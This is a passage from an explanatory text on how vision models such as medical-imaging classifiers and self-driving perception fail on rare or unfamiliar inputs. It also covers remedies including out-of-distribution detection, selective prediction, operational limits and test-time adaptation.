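Suppose the planner, which has perfect information, completes 90 of 100 unusual routes and a learned driver completes 50. The planner also fails on at most 10 of the learned driver's 50 failed routes, so a driver with accurate information could complete at least 40 of them. Those failures aren't all due to perception, because the planner also makes decisions differently. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to give the learned driver the true scene as well. If it then completed 80 routes, perception would account for a net 30 of the 40-route gap, and decisions for the other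 10.

Like ImageNet-A, neither benchmark is a random sample of what a system meets in use, so neither estimates a crash rate.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Medical imaging has a similar problem, but the unusual input is often an image of an ordinary patient from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on held-out images from the same sources and on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

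The results are AUC values. An AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Held-out X-rays from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | (none) | 0.815 |

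The combined model, trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, scored very well on images from those hospitals but worse on images from Indiana. Much of its high score was due to learning which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH, so the source alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the source was right on more than 99.9% of images.

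A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the patients without pneumonia came from NIH. In a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time, and the program ranks all of these pairs correctly. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count half and add about 0.13 to the AUC.

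Zech and colleagues then confirmed the cause with an experiment. They sampled images from the two sources so that pneumonia was either equally common at both or ten times more common at one. With the tenfold difference, scores rose on held-out images from the two sources but not on images from Indiana. The hospital is a spurious cue, and the failure is in recognition, since the Indiana X-rays were good enough for radiologists to read.

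Pooling data from different hospitals still had some value. The combined model scored highest of the three in Indiana, although the estimates are imprecise because few patients there had pneumonia. The danger is that a buyer might reasonably have expected the model to score 0.931 at a new hospital.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17, the dataset on which Miller and colleagues found no useful trend, consists of small patches of lymph node slides from several hospitals. The model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), networks trained on slides from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from those hospitals but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital they had not seen, so the error rate more than quadrupled.

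The colour of a stained tumour slide depends on the laboratory's chemicals and scanner. Pathologists adjust to these differences easily, but a vision model can lose accuracy on slides from a new hospital. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the stain colours of the training patches, which widened the range of colours to include the new hospital's. Accuracy there rose above 90%, so most of the loss had come from colour. The method worked because the researchers knew in advance that stain colour varied between hospitals and had nothing to do with the disease.

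### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Screening can go badly even when the model performs as designed. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede and colleagues (2020) examined a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system screens for retinal damage caused by diabetes and had performed as well as specialists in earlier tests on stored photographs.

In the clinics, nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images came out dim. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images for falling below its quality standard. Some of these looked readable to the nurses, who then had to try again or send the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day of work. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

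The problem began with image capture, and declining to answer was a defensible response. The developers had tested the model's accuracy on good photographs but had not measured how many photographs would be good. A test set of stored images usually leaves out discarded ones, which are the inputs that will cause trouble in the clinic.

In a later trial, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy (its sensitivity), compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who read the same images. Its accuracy was 94.7%, and theirs was 93.5%. The system therefore lost little accuracy on the images it accepted when it moved from the laboratory to clinics in another country, and the harder problem was getting an acceptable image from every patient.

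### Breast screening at twelve German sites

A larger, more recent deployment gave encouraging results. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists used an AI tool for 260,739 of them. The tool marked some scans as normal, and it prompted radiologists to look again when they judged a scan normal that it had rated highly suspicious.

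Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6%. They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the tool, so some bias may remain even though the team adjusted for differences between the groups.

The problem Zech and colleagues found could persist despite these results, because the two studies measured different things. Zech and colleagues tested a network alone, at a hospital it had never encountered. The German study measured radiologists using a tool they could overrule, which protects patients from many of the tool's recognition errors as long as the radiologists stay alert. The study therefore doesn't show how the tool would perform without them. Its combined figure for 12 sites could also include one where an unusual scanner makes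 the tool much less useful. A clinic has to check the tool on its own patients to know how well it works there.

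## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and limiting use

Developers can improve a model so that it gets more rare inputs right, or they can accept that it will get some wrong and design the system so that those mistakes do little harm. The German radiologists who could overrule their AI tool are an example of the second approach, and so is Tesla's warning to drivers when glare or fog impairs the cameras. Accuracy on rare inputs measures progress on the first approach, but success in the second depends on how many of the model's wrong answers the system acts on.

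### How a system flags an unfamiliar image

Out-of-distribution detection serves the second aim. It has three steps:

1. Compute a score for how familiar the image looks.
2. Compare the score with a threshold. Researchers usually pick the value that 95% of held-out images from the training source exceed.
3. If the score is below the threshold, use a fallback, such as asking for another photograph, sending the case to a specialist or slowing the car.

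The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier's raw class scores, called logits, can be any numbers. The softmax function turns each logit *z* into e^*z* and divides it by the sum of these values over all classes, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. An image with logits of 5, 1 and 0 has a top probability of 0.98, and an image with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 has a top probability of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would accept the first image and flag the second.

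Another family of scores uses the features that the network computes just before its last layer. The developer averages the features of each class's training images to get a centre μ_c, and measures how the features vary around the centres, Σ. For a new image with features *e(x)*, the score is

$$s(x) = -\min_{c}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images hardly vary.

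### Why classifiers miss unfamiliar objects

Neither score measures whether an image came from a different source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the softmax probability measures how hard it is to choose among the known classes. A network trained to separate cats from trucks need not learn what separates cats from dogs. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The feature distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

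The softmax probability also flags ordinary images as unfamiliar. A photograph that shows several ImageNet classes at once has a low top probability because the model has several reasonable answers. Li and colleagues found that the softmax probability separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Detectors that model the images themselves face the same difficulty. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one centred on 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds of input are equally common. A perfect model of familiar inputs gives 1.5 and −1.5 the same score because they are equally probable under that distribution. But 1.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −1.5 is about 148 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. A detector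 can't tell which value is more likely to be unfamiliar without some idea of where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

Detection of unfamiliar images improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues estimated the best result possible with a network's features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, trained on web-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC on a hard test set. A more complex classifier might do somewhat better.

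### Images close to the known classes

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O as a companion to ImageNet-A. They took the larger ImageNet-22K collection, removed ImageNet's own 1,000 classes, kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. For instance, *Tyrannosaurus* is not one of the 1,000 classes, but it looks much like triceratops, which is.

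They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 16.67%, the share of unfamiliar images in the mixture (2,000 of 12,000). The ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and the filter guaranteed that its score would be low. A ResNet-152 scored 18.0% and the transformer DeiT-base 24.8%, so other networks were also confident about these images.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, from September 2026, is harder because its images come from ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 validation images that were labeled with one of the 1,000 classes but whose objects belong to none of them. One image labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. The set covers 522 kinds of object, and 358 of the images show close relatives of the labeled class. The familiar and unfamiliar images were also collected the same way, so a detector can't rely on differences in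 style or image quality.

The usual measure is FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. The table gives FPR@95 for EVA-02, using whichever of 21 detectors did best on each set.

| Test set | Unfamiliar images | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO, checked by hand for known classes | 5,879 | 16.9% |
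| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The ImageNet-O figure overstates how well EVA-02 detects unfamiliar images, because the model had trained on the larger ImageNet collection that the images came from. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for models trained on that collection. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, sampling error is below 4 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

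With models such as CLIP, another method is to add names of things outside the class list. The detector measures how similar the image is to every name, multiplies each similarity by 100 and takes the exponential, so small differences have a large effect. Its score is the known classes' share of the total. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the nearest known class and 0.30 to "Denison barb", which is outside the list, the second name gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. The score falls to about 0.12, and the system flags the image.

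The largest SigLIP 2 model accepted 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when it used only the known class names. Adding general dictionary words lowered this to 68.9%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had a GPT model list 20 close relatives of each class, and the figure fell to 51.3%. With the correct 522 names, it was 6.0%. The image features were therefore good enough, but the model lacked a list of what might turn up. The 51.3% may be slightly too low, since descriptions from GPT-5.4 had helped the annotators name the images.

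### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 0.1% of a system's inputs are unusual, and a detector flags 95% of the unusual inputs and 1% of the ordinary ones. Among a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 unusual ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged inputs are unusual.

| Unusual inputs | Caught | False alarms on ordinary inputs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
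| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 91% |

The third row shows EVA-02's rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k. If 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them would need a false alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. A phone app can ask for a second photograph eleven times to catch one unusual image. A car that checks the road once a second would have 36 false alarms an hour, and braking at each of them would be dangerous. In the Thai eye clinics, a refusal could make a patient miss a day's work. The last row shows why conditions such as fog are easier to handle than isolated odd objects. Once a car is in a fog bank, most of its images are affected, so alarms are usually right, and the car can confirm them over several frames in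 a row.

### An unknown object, or a known one in an odd setting

If a model's class list doesn't include the Denison barb, a freshwater fish, the only correct response to a photo of one is to refuse to label it. A chair lying on its side still has a correct label, and a system that refuses it gives up an answer that a better model would get right. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection method, therefore treats known objects in changed light or style as familiar and tries to flag only new classes.

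Training a model to be unsure about strange images can make it worse at recognising familiar things that look strange. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to give equal probabilities to every known class when it sees images from outside those classes. It improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on altered images of known classes dropped by more than 10%.

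*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that detectors should also flag some images from known classes. Artefacts can make a medical scan useless for the task, and privacy rules and scanning costs prevent developers from collecting examples of every artefact. This is a good reason to reject a ruined scan, but not to reject every scan from a new machine. The distinction between known and unknown classes often matters less for a self-driving car, which should slow down for something lying across the road whether or not the model can name it.

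Telling known objects from unknown ones is also hard when conditions change for both. In rain, for example, all objects look different from the training images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that the scores of detectors built on the training distribution then drop to around 0.5, the level of guessing.

### Selective prediction

An alternative is to stop asking whether an input is unfamiliar and ask whether the answer is likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the model answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures such a system by two quantities. Let *g(x)* be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines. Then

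$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(f(x)\neq y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Coverage here means the share of inputs that the system answers, not how much the training data covers. Selective risk is the error rate on those answers. A model that would get 100 of 1,000 images wrong might decline the 200 it is least confident about, including 70 it would get wrong. Its coverage is then 80% and its selective risk is 30/800, or 3.75%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers both coverage and selective risk.

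Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish selective classification from out-of-distribution detection. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still let through the model's mistakes on familiar ones. If it also flagged altered images of known classes, it would discard any correct answers the model gave for them.

A weakness of the softmax score is that multiplying all logits by the same positive number can change which images the system declines, even though it never changes the model's answers. Suppose one image has logits 3, 2, −10 and −10, and another has 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.60, so the system would decline the second image before the first. If every logit is multiplied by 4, the top probabilities become 0.982 and 0.993, and the system would decline the first image before the second. The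 gap between the two largest logits, 1 for the first image and 1.5 for the second, ranks the images the same way at any scale.

Liang and colleagues tested EVA on a mix of ImageNet photographs and photographs of unknown classes. With most scores, the error rate on accepted images rose again when the threshold became very strict, almost to the rate when the model answered every image. This happened because the model's most confident answers included many photographs of the unknown classes. Two scores avoided the problem, one based on the gap between logits and the other on nearest neighbours.

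### Selective prediction under shift

A confidence threshold chosen on the original distribution can fail on a new one. *Selective risk*, the error rate on the inputs a model answers, stays low only if the model is still less confident when it is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that, as shifts became stronger, the inputs left after rejecting uncertain ones were no longer the easy ones. Its tests included tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data.

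*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much accuracy on altered satellite images rises when a model declines the 10% of images it is least confident about. The gain shrank to zero as the alterations became more severe. It turned negative for the most overconfident models, which means they would have been more accurate on the images they declined than on the ones they answered.

In models like CLIP, image-text similarity can be high even when the label is wrong. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with a score that also depends on how well an image's features match those of training images from the predicted class.

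The method needs as few as ten images per class, but they have to resemble the images the system will be used on, and after a distribution shift they no longer do.

Recalibrating the threshold on new data can sharply reduce coverage. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect on text requests, where the same mathematics applies. When 30% of requests fell outside the system's scope, the precision of an old threshold fell to 0.753. Correcting for the new proportions restored precision to 0.935, but coverage dropped to 0.455. When the correct answers changed for 10% of requests, recalibration led the system to decline everything. Monitoring was also slow to detect such changes. When 2.5% of the answers had changed, 2,000 checks detected the change in only 11.3% of cases.

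### Limits on use

A developer can also keep the model out of conditions in which it performs poorly. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. For a robotaxi, these may include certain streets, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo, for example, kept its cars off faster roads where flash floods might occur. For a medical model, they may include particular scanners and hospitals.

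Limiting when or where a model is used changes the distribution of images it receives. Using the pedestrian classifier from the day-and-night example only in daylight would cut its error from 15.5% to 5% without any change to the model. A clock can enforce limits on time and a map can enforce limits on location, so these limits still work when the vision model is confidently wrong. A limit on driving in fog is harder to enforce, because the car may have to detect the fog with the same cameras that the fog impairs.

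The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*, gives carmakers a way to organise this work. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see through glare. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

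| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at a flooded lane | Tests show that the car drives into the water |
| Unknown | A strange scene that nobody tested and the car handles | A strange scene that nobody tested and the car gets wrong |

Developers deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown hazards through varied testing and road driving. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though the standard leaves much of that criterion for them to set. They can use the Good–Turing estimate as part of their argument.

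Adding a sensor reduces risk if it fails in different conditions from the existing one. Suppose a camera misses 10% of obstacles in fog. A second identical camera will mostly miss the same ones. A radar that misses 5% of obstacles in any weather, independently of the camera, would reduce the share that both miss in fog to 0.5%. The benefit depends on how the car combines the two sensors. If either can trigger the brakes, the car will brake for false alarms from both. If both have to agree, the car will still fail to brake for the obstacles the camera misses in fog. An extra sensor also doesn't help if the car detects a flood but drives on.

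### Finding and generating rare scenes

The most direct way to make the model handle rare scenes correctly is to collect more of them. A company with many cars can have them save video when a driver takes over, the car brakes hard, or two versions of the software give different results. Staff then label the useful clips and retrain the model on them.

Suppose a scene occurs once in a million miles and the cars drive 10 million miles a day. If the trigger fires on half of these scenes, the company gets 5 clips a day and 1,000 in 200 days. With a hundredth of the mileage, it would need about 55 years. If the trigger also fires once per 1,000 ordinary miles, the 5 useful clips are mixed in with 10,000 others each day. Some failures don't fire the trigger at all. For example, a car can pass a stopped school bus without anyone braking.

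*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts ordinary front-camera videos of real rare events, such as dashcam recordings, into the multi-camera format that driving models train on. The program estimates the car's path, uses estimated depth to project the visible pixels into the missing cameras' views, and fills in the rest with a video generator. The result looks like a recording from a car with cameras all round.

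In July 2026 they reported tests of Alpamayo R1, a driving model from Nvidia, on 53 simulated rare events. Higher driving scores are better.

| Extra training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random drives and real rare scenes | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare scenes with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
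| The same, plus generated views for Waymo's rare scenes | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Scenes with generated views did nearly as well as fully recorded ones. But about 85% of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748 came from the random drives, so the model mainly lacked ordinary practice. The collision rates are also imprecise. Even with no collisions in 53 independent events, the true rate could be nearly 6% by the rule of three.

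Adding the Waymo scenes improved driving around cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but the score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Waymo data containing too few intersections where people or cones direct traffic. Adding rare scenes to the training data can therefore make a model worse at the kinds of rare scene that the new data has few of.

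### Adapting the model to incoming images

Test-time adaptation changes a model's behaviour while it is in use, without using labels. One common method makes many altered copies of an incoming photograph, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and adjusts a few parameters to make the combined prediction for those copies more certain. Other methods store features from earlier images, or take a vote among the predictions for the copies without changing the model.

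Huang, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) compared more than 20 test-time adaptation methods on one CLIP model in a controlled study, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* Here, "natural shifts" means the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The vector for each class name | 63.0% | 27.4% |
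| ZERO | Nothing (altered copies vote) | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| DeYO | Layers that rescale the features | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| R-TPT | The wording vectors in the prompt | 59.6% | 4.5% |

The best method for photographs and drawings was far from the best for corrupted images, on which R-TPT lost nearly all its accuracy. On ImageNet-A, TPS raised accuracy from 47.9% to 58.4%, but OpenAI's best zero-shot CLIP model scored 77.1% in 2021, so using a larger model helped more than adapting a small one. TPS also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 3.6 points, so part of its gain on the shifted datasets is general improvement.

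Most of the benefit came from the extra copies. With a single update, using more copies added 3.8 points for one method and 7.5 for another. Running 20 updates instead of one added about 4 points and took 15 times as long.

When Huang and colleagues let the updates accumulate instead of resetting the model between images, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. The method makes the model more certain of whatever it already predicts, so later updates reinforce early mistakes. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) found the same feedback loop on corrupted images, where many of the adapted model's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95. Their method adds a frozen DINOv2 network, which was trained without text, and discourages the model from assigning most images to a few classes. It beat the best earlier CLIP method by 4.8 points on ImageNet-C, but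 it requires running a second network on every image.

### Whether developers must know in advance what is rare

One objection to all these methods is that they work only on rare cases that somebody has already thought of. The objection is strongest against detectors that learn from examples of the unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "anything else" category. The network put bottles and cans in that category but failed on hamsters and mice. The Fi-ImageNet-1k results also support the objection, since the detector did well only once it had the right names.

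Collecting scenes from a vehicle fleet partly avoids the need to predict which scenes will be difficult. A driver who grabs the wheel marks a scene as difficult, but the method still misses failures that nobody notices. OpenLongTail depends on somebody having filmed the event and recognised it as rare. Test-time adaptation needs no list of rare images, but the developer has to guess the type of shift to choose a method, and adaptation cannot add a class that is missing from the model's list of classes.

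Limiting a system's use takes the least foresight, because the limits can specify what it may do and exclude everything else. A shuttle that runs one loop by day at 15 miles an hour avoids most motorway hazards, including those its designers never imagined, though it may still encounter a fallen tree on the loop.
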